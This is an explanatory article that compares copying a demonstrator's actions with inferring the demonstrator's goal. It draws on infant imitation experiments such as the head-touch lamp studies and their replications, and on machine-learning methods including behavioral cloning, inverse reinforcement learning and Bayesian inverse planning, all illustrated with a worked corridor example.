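# Copying a demonstrator's actions and inferring the demonstrator's goal

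## What a learner can take from a demonstration

People, other animals and, increasingly, machines learn tasks by watching others perform them. A demonstration is an observed or recorded performance of a task that a learner uses as an example. The demonstrator is the one performing the task, and may be a parent, a chimpanzee or a computer program. Machine-learning researchers usually call the demonstrator an "expert", even when the performance is mediocre.

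A learner can copy the demonstrator's actions, or it can infer the demonstrator's goal and reach it by its own means. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), a survey of machine-learning research, describes this as the difference between asking how an expert solves a task and asking why the expert behaves that way. The two approaches can produce identical behavior when the learner faces the same task in the same setting, but they lead to different behavior when the task or setting changes.

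### A parcel in a corridor

A person holding a parcel stands in the middle of a corridor, with one room four steps to the left and another four steps to the right. The left room has a red door. The person walks left. On the second step, the person steps beside a particular floor tile instead of on it, for no visible reason and without adding a step to the route. Two steps later, the person is in the left room and puts the parcel down.

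A learner who watched this could copy any of the following:

- The movements: the length of the stride, the swing of the hips round the tile, the grip on the parcel.
- The sequence of steps: left, left round the tile, left, left, put down, all in whatever gait the learner prefers.
- The result, a parcel in the left room. A learner who slides the parcel along the floor with one foot has reproduced this too.
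- The intended goal. Here it seems to coincide with the result, but it need not. If the person had tripped and dropped the parcel outside the door, the result would have been a parcel on the corridor floor, and the goal would still have been a parcel in the room.
- The reason for the goal. Perhaps whoever ordered the parcel works in the left room. Perhaps parcels in this building always go behind red doors.

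The learner can see the movements but not the reason for them, so it has to guess more the further down the list it goes. The detour doesn't fit neatly anywhere on the list. It may be a habit with no purpose, or the tile may be loose, in which case stepping round it served a second goal (arriving without a fall) that was not obvious from the demonstration.

### Imitation, emulation and mimicry

Psychologists have names for most of these. Imitation means reproducing both the demonstrator's actions and their result. Emulation means reproducing the result by whatever method the learner finds. Goal emulation is emulation aimed at the result the demonstrator intended, even if the demonstrator never achieved it. Mimicry means copying the actions without understanding what they are for. A mimic copies the whole walk, including the sidestep, without knowing that the parcel matters.

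Those definitions are workable, but the literature has long used the terms inconsistently. Heyes (2024) recounts in *Imitation* that at the turn of the twentieth century, the French sociologist Gabriel Tarde and the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin used "imitation" for any influence of one mind on another. By 1900 the British ethologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan was objecting that this was too broad, and later attempts at a stricter definition produced many new terms. Under Heyes's own narrow definition, an observer imitates when, after watching a model, parts of the observer's body move in a similar way to the same parts of the model's body. By that standard, a learner who copies the sequence of steps in a quite different gait is at best a partial imitator.

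The meaning of "emulation" has also changed. The psychologist Michael Tomasello adopted the term in 1990 for cases in which an observer learns something about objects, such as what causes what, by watching others use them. In the corridor, the observer might learn that the left door opens with a push. Emulation in this sense requires no understanding of anyone's goal, so some researchers added "goal emulation" as a separate category, as Nielsen explains in *Copying Actions and Copying Outcomes* (2006). In Nielsen's own scheme, the imitator and the emulator both understand the goal, but only the imitator copies the specific actions. His experiments with one- and two-year-olds used a simpler criterion, counting children as imitating if they tried to open a box with an object, as the model had, even if the box stayed shut.

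Other authors define these terms differently. The review *Social learning in humans and other animals* includes the goal in its definitions of both terms, while *The direct perception hypothesis* calls the role of goal understanding in emulation controversial. Heyes uses "mimicry" for copying actions already familiar to the observer, whether or not the observer understands them. So "chimpanzees emulate" can mean that they understand what the demonstrator wanted, or that they do not, depending on the author.

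Telling the processes apart requires a controlled experiment, because a single learner who walks left with a parcel might have gone left anyway. Heyes describes the two-action test as the gold standard for imitation. In the corridor, an experimenter would show some learners a person who steps round the tile and others a person who treads on it. If the learners who saw the detour make it more often than the others, they learned it from the demonstration. A "ghost control" removes the demonstrator, so that the parcel glides into the left room untouched. Learners who then deliver parcels to the left room can have copied only what happened to the parcel. Heyes rates this method below the two-action test as a test of imitation, because a visible person may only draw extra attention to the object.

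### The same walk in the terms of machine learning

Engineers describe the walk in terms of states, actions and a horizon. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as a minimal set of variables that, together with future inputs, determines the system's future regardless of its past. The corridor needs only two variables, the agent's position (from −4 at the left room, through 0 in the middle, to 4 at the right room) and whether it is holding the parcel. An action is what the agent does in a state. Here the actions are a step left, a step right, either step taken round a tile, and putting the parcel down. The horizon, H, is the number of steps in the task, which is 5 here because the agent takes four strides and then puts the parcel down.

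A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state. The demonstration supplies five entries of one:

| Position, parcel in hand | Demonstrated action |
|---|---|
| 0 | step left |
| −1 | step left, round the tile |
| −2 | step left |
| −3 | step left |
| −4 | put the parcel down |

A person holding the parcel could stand in nine positions. For the four to the right of the middle there is no example.

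A reward function assigns numerical scores to states or actions to represent what an agent is trying to achieve. One candidate for the corridor gives 1 when the parcel is in the left room and 0 otherwise. Subtracting a small amount for every step also makes a direct walk score better than a wandering one. The reward function describes the same behavior as the policy without listing the actions, so the learner has to work them out.

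Behavioral cloning trains a policy by supervised learning (fitting a function to labelled examples) to predict the demonstrator's action in each observed situation. Inverse planning infers the demonstrator's goal by finding which goal would lead a roughly rational planner to act the same way. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function under which the demonstrated behavior is good, usually so that the learner can then optimize that function. Arora and Doshi (2018) describe this as modeling another agent's preferences from its behavior, which spares an engineer from writing the reward function by hand.

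The term "imitation learning" can mislead readers who move between machine learning and psychology. Gammelli and colleagues, like Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, use it for both behavioral cloning and inverse reinforcement learning. A psychologist would put inverse reinforcement learning closer to goal emulation and behavioral cloning closer to mimicry, since behavioral cloning doesn't require the policy to represent what the actions are for.

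The standard early example of cloning is ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. Pomerleau trained the first version, described in *ALVINN* (1988), on 1,200 simulated road images rather than on a driver's actions. Each image was labelled with the curve that would bring the van to the center of the road seven meters ahead. The network then drove the real van along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), Pomerleau reported training a later version on camera images while a person drove, with the person's current steering direction as the target. After about five minutes of training at roughly four miles per hour, the network could steer the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour.

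Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalized the other route, inferring the demonstrator's goal, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behavior that maximizes it. Ng and Russell instead asked how to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behavior, and reported that a large set of reward functions will usually fit the same behavior. They had two uses in mind, acquiring a skill from someone who already has it and finding out what a natural system optimizes. Course slides from McGill University (2024) give foraging bees and birdsong as examples of the second use. The first rests on the idea that a reward function is the most succinct and transferable definition of a task, which the slides label a presupposition. How well that idea holds depends on what the learner has to transfer the task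 to.

### Four kinds of change

If the learner has the same starting point, corridor and errand as the demonstrator, and a similar body, it will deliver the parcel to the left room whether it copies the demonstrator's walk or pursues the goal. Changing the starting point, the corridor, the body or the errand can make the two approaches lead to different results.

Suppose the learner starts from a new position, position 2, which is two steps to the right of the middle. If it replays the stored sequence, it takes four steps left, sidesteps an ordinary tile at position 0 on the way, and puts the parcel down at position −2, still in the corridor. If it pursues the goal instead, it walks six steps and delivers the parcel.

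A cloned policy falls somewhere between these, because it ties actions to situations rather than to a count of steps. The demonstration covers the situations from position 0 onward. At positions 2 and 1 the policy has no example, so its output depends on how the fitted function extends beyond its data. It will probably output "step left" there, since every move in the data goes left. ALVINN shows that such extension can work. Pomerleau reports that the network drove along parts of the road that had not appeared in its training, although those parts were still road and the task was the same.

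If builders move the left room two steps further out, replaying the demonstrator's actions leaves the parcel two steps short. A cloned policy that uses only the position number also stops short, while one that uses a camera image may continue until a doorway fills the view. A learner that pursues the goal can handle the new distance, but unlike a copier, it must know or be able to explore the new layout and plan a route through it.

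Inferring a goal can also fail when the layout changes. Suppose a demonstrator walks once to the left room, which has a red door, and painters later make the right door red and the left door grey. The learner cannot tell from that one walk whether the demonstrator meant to go to the left room or to the room with the red door, which are now different rooms.

A learner with a different body or interface may be unable to copy the demonstrator's actions literally. A wheeled robot has no hips to swing round a tile. Gammelli and colleagues note that a human may demonstrate actions a robot cannot directly execute. Someone can translate the sequence of steps, so that "step left" becomes "roll left by one stride", but the demonstration does not contain the translation. A person who must steer the robot from a screen with arrow keys also needs a translation. Results carry over more easily than actions.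 In Heyes's example, an observer can reproduce how a potato and a fork move across a plate without copying how the other person holds the fork. But a robot that aims only to reach the left room rolls straight over the tile, and if the tile is loose, it needed the detour it ignored.

Last, the purpose may change. Suppose the person who ordered the parcel moves to the right-hand room. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that recovering a reward function helps where direct imitation fails because the environment's dynamics or the task specification has changed. The corridor example only partly supports this for a changed task. A reward of 1 for a parcel in the left room is now the wrong reward, and a learner that optimizes it delivers to an empty room as dependably as the copier does. Its advantage is that its goal is a separate part that someone can replace. If it is told that the goal is now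 the right room, it can plan the new route without another demonstration, whereas the copier needs somebody to walk right with a parcel. To change direction unprompted, a learner would have to know that parcels go to whoever ordered them, which the demonstration didn't show.

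## How infants choose between the method and the goal

Infants copy what adults do with objects well before they can explain what anyone is trying to do, so psychologists hand the infant the object after a demonstration and record what the infant does with it. Between about 12 and 19 months, infants sometimes copy an adult's unusual method and sometimes try for the same result without it. Most of the research is about what makes them do one or the other.

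### Copying an odd method

Meltzoff (1988), in *Infant Imitation After a 1-Week Delay*, showed twelve 14-month-olds six actions on six objects. Most were ordinary, such as pulling apart a dumbbell-shaped toy. In the unusual one, the experimenter leaned forward from the waist and touched the top of a box with his forehead, and the box lit up. The infants watched but could not handle the objects until a week later, when the light was disconnected so that it could not prompt them. Eight of the 12 touched the box with their foreheads, or tried to and came within about ten centimeters.

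None of the 24 infants in two control groups used their heads, although half of them had seen the box light up while the experimenter held it by its sides and a hidden foot switch turned on the light. The eight infants who did use their heads had evidently learned the method from the demonstration and remembered it for a week. Like the sidestep round the tile in the corridor, the head touch did not seem necessary for the result.

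### Finishing what an adult failed to do

*Understanding the Intentions of Others* (Meltzoff, 1995) reports a later experiment in which some infants saw only failed attempts. Meltzoff divided forty 18-month-olds into four groups of ten. The first group saw an experimenter complete five acts: pull the dumbbell apart, push a recessed button with a stick, hang a loop on a prong, lower some beads into a cylinder and fit a plastic square over a peg. The second saw him try each act three times and fail. For example, his hand slipped off the dumbbell, and the beads fell outside the cylinder. He did not frown or say anything about failing. The third saw him handle the objects for the same length of time without attempting the acts, and the fourth saw no demonstration.

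Infants who had seen only failures completed the acts in 80 percent of trials, compared with 76 percent for those who had seen the acts succeed. The control groups completed them in 20 and 24 percent. Infants in the failure group were also about as quick as those who had seen success, so they probably did not find the answer by trial and error. The 18-month-olds also paid some attention to method. Nine of the ten infants in the handling group copied at least one of the experimenter's arbitrary movements, such as sliding the loop along the top edge of a screen.

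Meltzoff then tested whether the movements alone suggested the goal. He built a device with two pincers that gripped the dumbbell, pulled outward and slipped off, much as the hands had. Of the 30 infants who watched a person fail to pull the dumbbell apart, 60 percent pulled it apart themselves, compared with 10 percent of the 30 who watched the device. Both groups had watched almost continuously. Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds interpret people, but not objects, in terms of goals and intentions.

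A less demanding explanation is that the infants learned only about the objects from the failed attempts, and nothing about the experimenter. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, suggested two ways this could happen. When the experimenter missed the cylinder with the beads, the beads still crossed its rim, which may have drawn the infants' attention to the two parts that belong together, an effect psychologists call stimulus enhancement. The infants may also have learned what beads and a cylinder can do by watching the beads move, which would be emulation in Tomasello's original sense.

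To test the second idea, they showed some infants the objects at the start and again at the end, with a screen hiding everything the experimenter did in between. Forty 19-month-olds took part, ten in each of four groups:

| What the infants saw | Target acts within 20 seconds | Target act as the first action |
|---|---|---|
| The complete act | 76% | 60% |
| Failed attempts | 54% | 32% |
| Start and end states only | 48% | 26% |
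| Unrelated handling | 25% | 12% |

Over 20 seconds, the first three groups did not differ reliably. In a second experiment, infants who saw only the relevant parts of the objects placed together produced as many target acts as infants who saw the failures. Huang and colleagues also looked at what infants did first. Those who saw failed attempts usually did something other than the target act. The researchers asked why infants who had worked out the experimenter's intention would not carry it out straight away. The infants may instead have discovered the act while exploring.

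These results weaken Meltzoff's conclusion without overturning it. Each group had only ten infants, and the start-and-end group did not differ reliably from the handling group either. The pincer result is also hard to explain by object movements alone, since the dumbbell moved in much the same way in both demonstrations. However, Meltzoff used the pincers only with the dumbbell, whose two halves are already joined, and stimulus enhancement is most plausible for the other four tasks, in which the infant has to bring two separate things together.

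Both sides agree that the infants were not copying what they saw. In Huang's experiment, only 6 percent of infants' first actions after they watched a failed attempt repeated the failure. The two sides disagree about whether the infants got the missing result from the person or from the objects.

### The same movement as a means or an end

Bellagamba and Tomasello (1999) found that 12-month-olds seldom complete an act they have only seen fail. In *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006) point out that this doesn't mean they have no grasp of goals. The task requires infants to imagine a result nobody has shown them and then produce it.

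Carpenter, Call and Tomasello (2005) used a task without that extra demand. An adult made a toy mouse hop across a mat, ending either inside a toy house or on the bare mat. The infants tended to put the mouse in the house without hopping it when there was a house, and to copy the hop when there wasn't. According to Schwier and colleagues, 12-month-olds copied the action when it was an end in itself but not when it was a means to something else.

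Bekkering, Wohlschläger and Gattis (2000) found a similar ordering in preschool children. An adult touched one ear or the other, sometimes reaching across the body with the opposite hand, and asked the children to do the same. The children reached for the correct ear but preferred to use the hand on the same side. When the adult touched only one ear throughout, that preference disappeared. The researchers proposed that children organize what they copy by its goals. When there are two ears to choose between, the ear is the main goal and children neglect the choice of hand, but when the ear never varies, they can copy the hand movement instead.

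On this view, a child only needs to rank the goal of an action above the means. This doesn't explain why Meltzoff's 14-month-olds copied the head touch, which was only a means of turning on the light.

### The rational-imitation account

In *Rational Imitation in Preverbal Infants*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) repeated the head touch with 27 infants aged 14 months and varied whether the adult's hands were free. The adult pressed the lamp with her forehead either after laying her hands on the table or while pretending to be cold and holding a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, 69 percent of the infants who had seen her with free hands touched the lamp with their heads, compared with 21 percent of those who had seen her with occupied hands.

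On this interpretation, the infant first identifies the result, the lamp lighting up. Pressing the lamp with a hand would be easier, so the infant considers why the adult used her head. If her hands were busy with a blanket, that explains it, and the infant, whose own hands are free, presses the lamp with a hand. If the adult's hands were free, the infant infers that she must have had some other reason for using her head, and copies the head touch without knowing what the reason was.

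In the corridor example, suppose a bucket stood on the tile when the person stepped round it, but someone has since removed it. A learner who reasons this way walks straight over the tile. If there was never a bucket, the learner also steps round the tile, assuming the person knew something about it. Copying the method here depends on inferring the goal, because learners find a method odd only if they know what it was for and can think of an easier one.

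Schwier and colleagues tested the idea on thirty-two 12-month-olds with a toy dog and a cardboard house. The experimenter walked the dog up to the front door, paused, and then made it leap in through the chimney. During the demonstration, the door was locked shut for half of the infants and open for the other half. The door was always open when the infants took their turn. Of the infants who had seen the dog ignore an open door, 81 percent used the chimney at least once in two trials, compared with 44 percent of those who had seen a closed door.

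The overall result fits the account, but the two groups did not differ reliably on the first trial. Nearly all of the difference came from the second trial, after the infants had taken a turn and seen the demonstration again.

Infants in these experiments also keep using the easy method when they copy the odd one. Most of Schwier's infants put the dog through the door at some point, and those who used both routes in one trial always used the door first. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, note that all of Gergely's infants pressed the lamp with their hands, including those who also used their heads.

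### Posture and distraction

The blanket also changed the adult's posture. Paulus, Hunnius, Vissers and Bekkering (2011) noticed that infants have to put their hands on the table to steady themselves when they lean down to a lamp. The adult with free hands also had hers on the table, so her posture matched the infant's, while the adult in the blanket had hers against her body. The researchers think that seeing an action activates the observer's own program for performing it, and does so more strongly when the two bodies match. This process, which they call motor resonance, requires no reasoning about the adult's choices. Bekkering also co-wrote the original study.

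Paulus and colleagues added conditions that separated the position of the adult's hands from whether they were free. In one, the adult kept her hands on the table but rested each on a ball. In another, she held her hands up in the air, and in a third, a large button fastened the blanket, leaving her hands free underneath it. Infants copied the head touch most in the two conditions where the hands rested on the table, whether they were empty or on balls. In a later experiment, they mounted the lamp so that infants could reach it without supporting themselves, and the difference in copying between the free-hands and occupied-hands conditions disappeared.

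In *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) replied to a companion paper from Paulus's group, which had used the button again. They argued that a one-year-old may not know what a button on a blanket does, and may have forgotten by the time of the head touch that the adult had used her hands earlier. An infant who sees no hands may assume they are busy. In another condition of the companion paper, the lamp never lit up and few infants copied the head touch. Paulus's group counted this against rational imitation, since the adult's hands were free. But if the lamp stays dark, lighting it can't be the goal, and Buttelmann and Zmyj doubted that the rational account predicts copying in that case. Their objections do not address the condition in which the adult's hands rested on balls.

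Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suggested a simpler explanation. Infants may miss the head touch because they are staring at the blanket, since a woman suddenly wrapping herself in one is a strange sight. The researchers tested 58 infants in four conditions. In the two that repeated the original experiment, 71 percent copied the head touch when the woman's hands were free, compared with 29 percent when they were occupied.

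In the third condition, the adult put on the blanket at the start of a five-minute warm-up and played ball with the infant without using her hands. By the time she pressed the lamp, the infant was used to the blanket. Her hands were as busy as before, and the infant had more time to notice that they were, so the rational account predicts little copying. But 73 percent of the infants copied her. This is also a problem for motor resonance, because her posture still did not match theirs.

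In the fourth condition, the adult's hands were free, but she set two boxes with red smiley faces on the table as distractors. The copying rate fell to 53 percent, which did not differ reliably from the rate in either of the original conditions.

Beisert and colleagues slightly overstated their results when they took them to rule out the rational account. After watching an adult spend several minutes kicking a ball and managing without her hands, an infant may think she is playing a no-hands game and copy the head touch as part of it. Their experiment can't distinguish that possibility from distraction.

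### When the difference does not appear

Heimann and colleagues tried to replicate the 2002 result but could not. They tested 30 infants with an average age of 16.6 months in a laboratory, and 33 with an average age of 13.3 months at home or in daycare. The infants watched the head touch and were given the lamp about 30 minutes later in the first study and 10 minutes later in the second. Many of them copied the action, so they had remembered it, but it made no difference whether the adult's hands had been visible or under a blanket.

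Three other comparisons had shown a large difference, including one by Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013):

| Study | Infants | Copied, hands free or visible | Copied, hands occupied or covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gergely, Bekkering and Király | 27 | 69% | 21% |
| Beisert and colleagues, original conditions | 28 | 71% | 29% |
| Király, Csibra and Gergely | 34 | 65% | 24% |
| Heimann and colleagues, both studies | 63 | 46% | 46% |

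A study with groups as small as Heimann's could miss a real difference of up to about 25 percentage points, but probably not one of 48 points. So either the original difference arose by chance, which the two replications make unlikely, or something in the procedure affects the result.

The most likely reason for the different result is that Heimann's experimenter put the blanket on without explaining why. In the other studies the adult acted cold, and in Király's she shuddered and told a colleague she was cold. An infant who doesn't know why the adult is wrapped up may not conclude that she is unable to use her hands. Zmyj, Daum and Aschersleben (2009) found something similar with 12-month-olds, who changed what they copied when the adult's hands were tied to the table, even without a verbal explanation, but not when her hands were only covered. This explanation is hard to reconcile with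 Beisert's study, where the warm-up also made the constraint very obvious and the infants copied anyway.

### Whether knowing the goal helps an infant copy

A more direct test is to measure whether an infant anticipates the goal and then whether that infant copies. Sieber, Czarnomski and colleagues (2025), in *The Relation Between Goal‐Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation*, did this with 104 12-month-olds. An experimenter sitting across the table took a hat off a toy pig and put it back on, four times, while an eye tracker recorded when the infant looked at the pig's head. On average, the infants looked there 288 milliseconds before the hat arrived.

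After a 15-minute delay, only 18 of the infants put the hat back on or tried to. During the demonstration, they had looked ahead by 493 milliseconds on average, compared with 245 for the rest. They had not watched the demonstration for reliably longer. But they also scored higher on a standard test of cognitive development, and once Sieber and colleagues controlled for that score, gaze no longer reliably predicted copying. More advanced infants may simply be better at both looking ahead and copying. With so few imitators and only one rather difficult task, the study could have missed a modest link between the two.

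Showing infants the goal beforehand seems to help them learn a method. In *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool by Observation?*, Fagard and colleagues describe an experiment in which 70 infants aged 16 months had the chance to fetch a toy car with a rake, a task that infants of that age don't manage unaided. Some saw the experimenter pick up the rake and pull in the car. Others first saw her stretch toward the car and heard her say that she couldn't get it. According to the editorial *Infants' Understanding and Production of Goal-Directed Actions*, infants were more likely to learn to use the tool when they had seen what she wanted.

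These findings don't settle why infants copy the head touch selectively. Infants clearly do so under some conditions, since even critics of the rational account have reproduced the effect. But the rational account did not predict that infants would also copy a woman whose hands were plainly busy, as they did in both Beisert's warm-up condition and Paulus's condition with the balls. Posture and blankets cannot explain the results with the toy dog, because the experimenter moved it by hand in the same way whether the door was open or shut.

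Király, Csibra and Gergely, two of whom wrote the 2002 paper, have since changed their explanation. They found that the difference between free and occupied hands was much smaller when the adult did the head touch without looking at the infant or speaking. They now think infants copy an unexplained method largely because the adult appears to be teaching it to them.

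## Inferring a goal by reasoning backwards from actions

Inverse planning is a mathematical version of the kind of reasoning that infants use, according to the rational-imitation account. For each goal a person might have had, the observer estimates how likely someone with that goal would be to act as the person did.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, combines the answers:

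P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The prior, P(goal), is how probable the goal seemed before the person moved. The likelihood, P(actions | goal), is the probability that a person with that goal would take the observed actions. The observer multiplies the two for each goal on a list, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results, the posterior probabilities P(goal | actions), add up to 1.

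### How rational to assume people are

The likelihood depends on how well the observer thinks people plan. If the observer assumes that people always take the shortest route, a single misstep rules out the true goal for good. Many models therefore assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose good actions but sometimes don't:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

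The value of an action is the reward the person can expect after taking it, minus the costs. The number β (beta) sets how reliably people choose the best action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is very large they almost always choose the best action. For any β in between, they make small mistakes fairly often but rarely choose an action much worse than the best one.

In the corridor, suppose the observer considers only the two rooms, thinks them equally likely, sets β to 1 and charges 1 for every step. The person takes one step left. For someone heading to the left room, that leaves 3 steps, or 4 in all. A step right would have left 5, or 6 in all. The two actions therefore have values of −4 and −6, and the probability of stepping left is

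exp(−4) / (exp(−4) + exp(−6)) ≈ 0.88

For someone heading to the right room, the same calculation gives 0.12. The priors are equal, so the posterior for the left room is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88. After a second step left, the posterior is 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²), or about 0.98.

A different β changes how much the observer reads into each step:

| Steps left so far | Left room, β = 0.5 | Left room, β = 1 | Left room, β = 2 |
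|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.95 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

The inference also depends on the prior. If nine in ten parcels go to the room on the right, the first step to the left raises the probability that the goal is the left room only from 0.10 to 0.45, and the second raises it to 0.86.

The observer can infer the goal before the parcel arrives. If the person trips and drops it after the third step, the left room is already the obvious destination. Inverse planning can therefore recover a goal from a failed attempt, as Meltzoff believed the 18-month-olds in his study did.

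### Judging the goals of moving dots

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people's judgments follow this calculation. In the experiment, 16 volunteers watched a dot move across a grid of 17 by 9 squares, seen from above, toward one of three marked goals, A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. The researchers told the volunteers that the dots were intelligent aliens, then paused the animation partway and asked them to rate how likely each goal was.

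When the wall was solid, a dot going round it could have been heading for A or B, and the volunteers rated the two about equally likely. When the wall had a gap, the shortest route to B went through the gap, so volunteers who saw the dot go round the wall instead rated B less likely.

In a second experiment, 16 volunteers saw a longer path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 volunteers watched up to four complete paths by one alien, then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. One route was direct, and the other passed through a place where the alien might have been stopping.

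The researchers compared four models that differ in what they allow a goal to be. The figures are correlations with the volunteers' judgments, where 1 is a perfect match:

| What the model assumes about the goal | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed place | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A place that may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed place, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
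| Whatever the latest move headed toward | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last model is a rule of thumb that ignores everything before the latest move. It did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because on most trials the latest move and the whole path pointed to the same goal. It went wrong when the latest moves fitted both A and B and only the earlier part of the route favored one. In the third experiment it did much worse than the model with stops.

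The volunteers in that experiment expected another stop when the alien had gone well out of its way, and expected it more strongly when the alien had passed through the same place from several starting points. The same reasoning applies to the tile in the corridor. Sidestepping the tile doesn't lengthen the walk, so someone who doesn't care about it might be equally likely to go round it or over it. Such a person would sidestep it on all five walks only once in 32 times, so an observer might reasonably suspect that avoiding the tile is a goal in itself.

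These correlations are impressive, but the kind of goal that fitted best changed with the task, and so did β, which ranged from 0.5 to 5 in the best-fitting models. The experiments support the idea that people do something like inverse planning. They are weaker evidence about which goals people consider outside the laboratory, because the possible goals were marked on the screen in the first two experiments.

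### What effort reveals

In the corridor calculation, the observer already knew the cost of a step. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) proposed that people also estimate costs, using an informal theory called the naive utility calculus. People assume that others choose whatever brings the greatest reward after subtracting the costs, and use those choices to estimate both the rewards and the costs.

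Suppose the person starts at position 2, two steps from the right room and six from the left, and still goes left. The left room is then probably worth at least four steps more to them than the right room. If they had gone right, the observer would have learned less, because the person might prefer the right room, have no preference, or prefer the left room but not enough to walk four extra steps. Liu, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Spelke (2017) reported that even ten-month-olds infer how much an agent values a goal from the effort it makes to reach it.

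An observer can infer effort from choices in the same way. If the person usually walks to the left room but settles for the right one when the parcel is heavy, the observer can infer that the weight makes each step harder. A single choice could reflect either a strong preference or an easy walk, so the observer has to see the person choose under different conditions.

Observers can also use a person's effort to infer how something works. *Cause and Intent* (Goodman, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2009) gave stories to 15 participants. In one, a coworker at a plant nursery pours a yellow liquid and a blue liquid on some dying flowers at the same time, and the flowers recover. The recovery alone doesn't show which liquid was responsible. But pouring takes effort, so a coworker who knew that one liquid was enough would not have bothered with the other.

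The participants divided $100 in bets among the possible causes, and across the stories they bet most on both actions being needed together. They bet less on that explanation when, in the story, they found and poured the liquids themselves. The inference depends on the demonstrator knowing what works, because if the coworker is guessing, the second liquid may be useless.

### When the demonstrator is teaching

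So far the demonstrator has acted as if nobody were watching. Someone who wants to teach will often act differently. In a model presented in 2016 by Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, the teacher imagines an observer doing inverse planning and chooses a path that would lead that observer to the right answer:

P(path | goal being taught) ∝ P(goal | path)^α

The term P(goal | path) is the observer's posterior, and α sets how strongly the teacher favors the most informative path.

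To test the model, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online and had them move through a grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal, and the other half earned one based on how well a partner did after watching their moves. For two of the goals, one short route distinguished the true goal from its neighbors better than another did. People whose bonus depended on a partner took the more informative route on an average of 1.8 trials out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the other group, even though arriving at the goal would have revealed it anyway.

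A second experiment used a grid of colored tiles, some of which deducted points. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes across the grid. People who were demonstrating it deliberately walked over the safe colors, and some looped back and forth where two safe colors met. An observer who doesn't realize this is a lesson might conclude that the person likes those tiles. Even so, the researchers found that standard inverse reinforcement learning, which doesn't account for teaching, learned better from people who were demonstrating the task than from people who were only doing it.

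An observer who recognizes that a demonstration is a lesson can learn more from it. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a literal observer, who assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task, from a pragmatic observer, who assumes that the demonstrator also chose the actions to influence what a literal observer would conclude. Suppose the demonstrator steps around a tile once, and doing so takes no extra effort. A literal observer learns almost nothing from this. A pragmatic observer may infer that the demonstrator cares about the tile, because a teacher who didn't would have walked straight over it to avoid confusing anyone.

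This is close to the teaching explanation that Király, Csibra and Gergely now favor for the head touch. It also suggests how copying a teacher can go wrong. If the sidestep was only a habit, the pragmatic observer has mistaken it for something the demonstrator meant to teach.

### Planners who make mistakes

The noisy action model describes someone who knows the best route and occasionally slips. But people also take bad routes because they haven't thought far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a maze with three gems and several locked doors, in which each key works only once. An agent that wants the blue gem uses its first key on a door that brings it closer, without noticing that it needed to collect two other keys first, and can no longer reach the gem. An observer who assumes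 that the agent plans well would see this as strong evidence that it never wanted the blue gem.

The researchers instead modeled an agent that searches for a plan up to a randomly varying limit, carries out the partial plan it has found, then searches again. The observer keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. As the agent moves, the observer gives more weight to guesses that match its actions, drops those that don't, and extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it.

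Extending plans only when necessary also saves a lot of computation. The older method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, works out in advance how an agent with each possible goal would act from each state. In the maze, which has roughly 100,000 states, it took an average of 154 seconds per observed step, compared with 0.86 seconds for the new method. On a small taxi task with 125 states, the older method was faster.

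In a pilot study with eight people and ten paths through the maze, the new method's judgments correlated with the human ones at 0.89. The older method's correlation was 0.51, even though it had the agent's paths in advance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried the new method on paths produced by five people. Three quarters of the way through a path, it ranked the correct goal first in 79 percent of cases in the maze and 73 percent in a word-building task.

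The observer's model of the planner still has to be roughly right. When the researchers gave simulated agents in the word-building task a much cruder way of estimating their distance from the goal, accuracy fell from 87 to 43 percent. Part of the drop came from the agents behaving so erratically that their actions revealed little about their goals.

### Goals that nobody put on the list

Suppose the person wants to get tape from a cupboard two steps to the left of the middle of the corridor before taking the parcel to the right room. After the person takes those two steps, an observer who has listed only the two rooms as possible goals gives the left room a probability of 0.98. The observer can't tell from the posterior probabilities that a goal is missing, because they always add up to 1 across the listed goals. When the person walks back to the middle, the observer returns to even odds.

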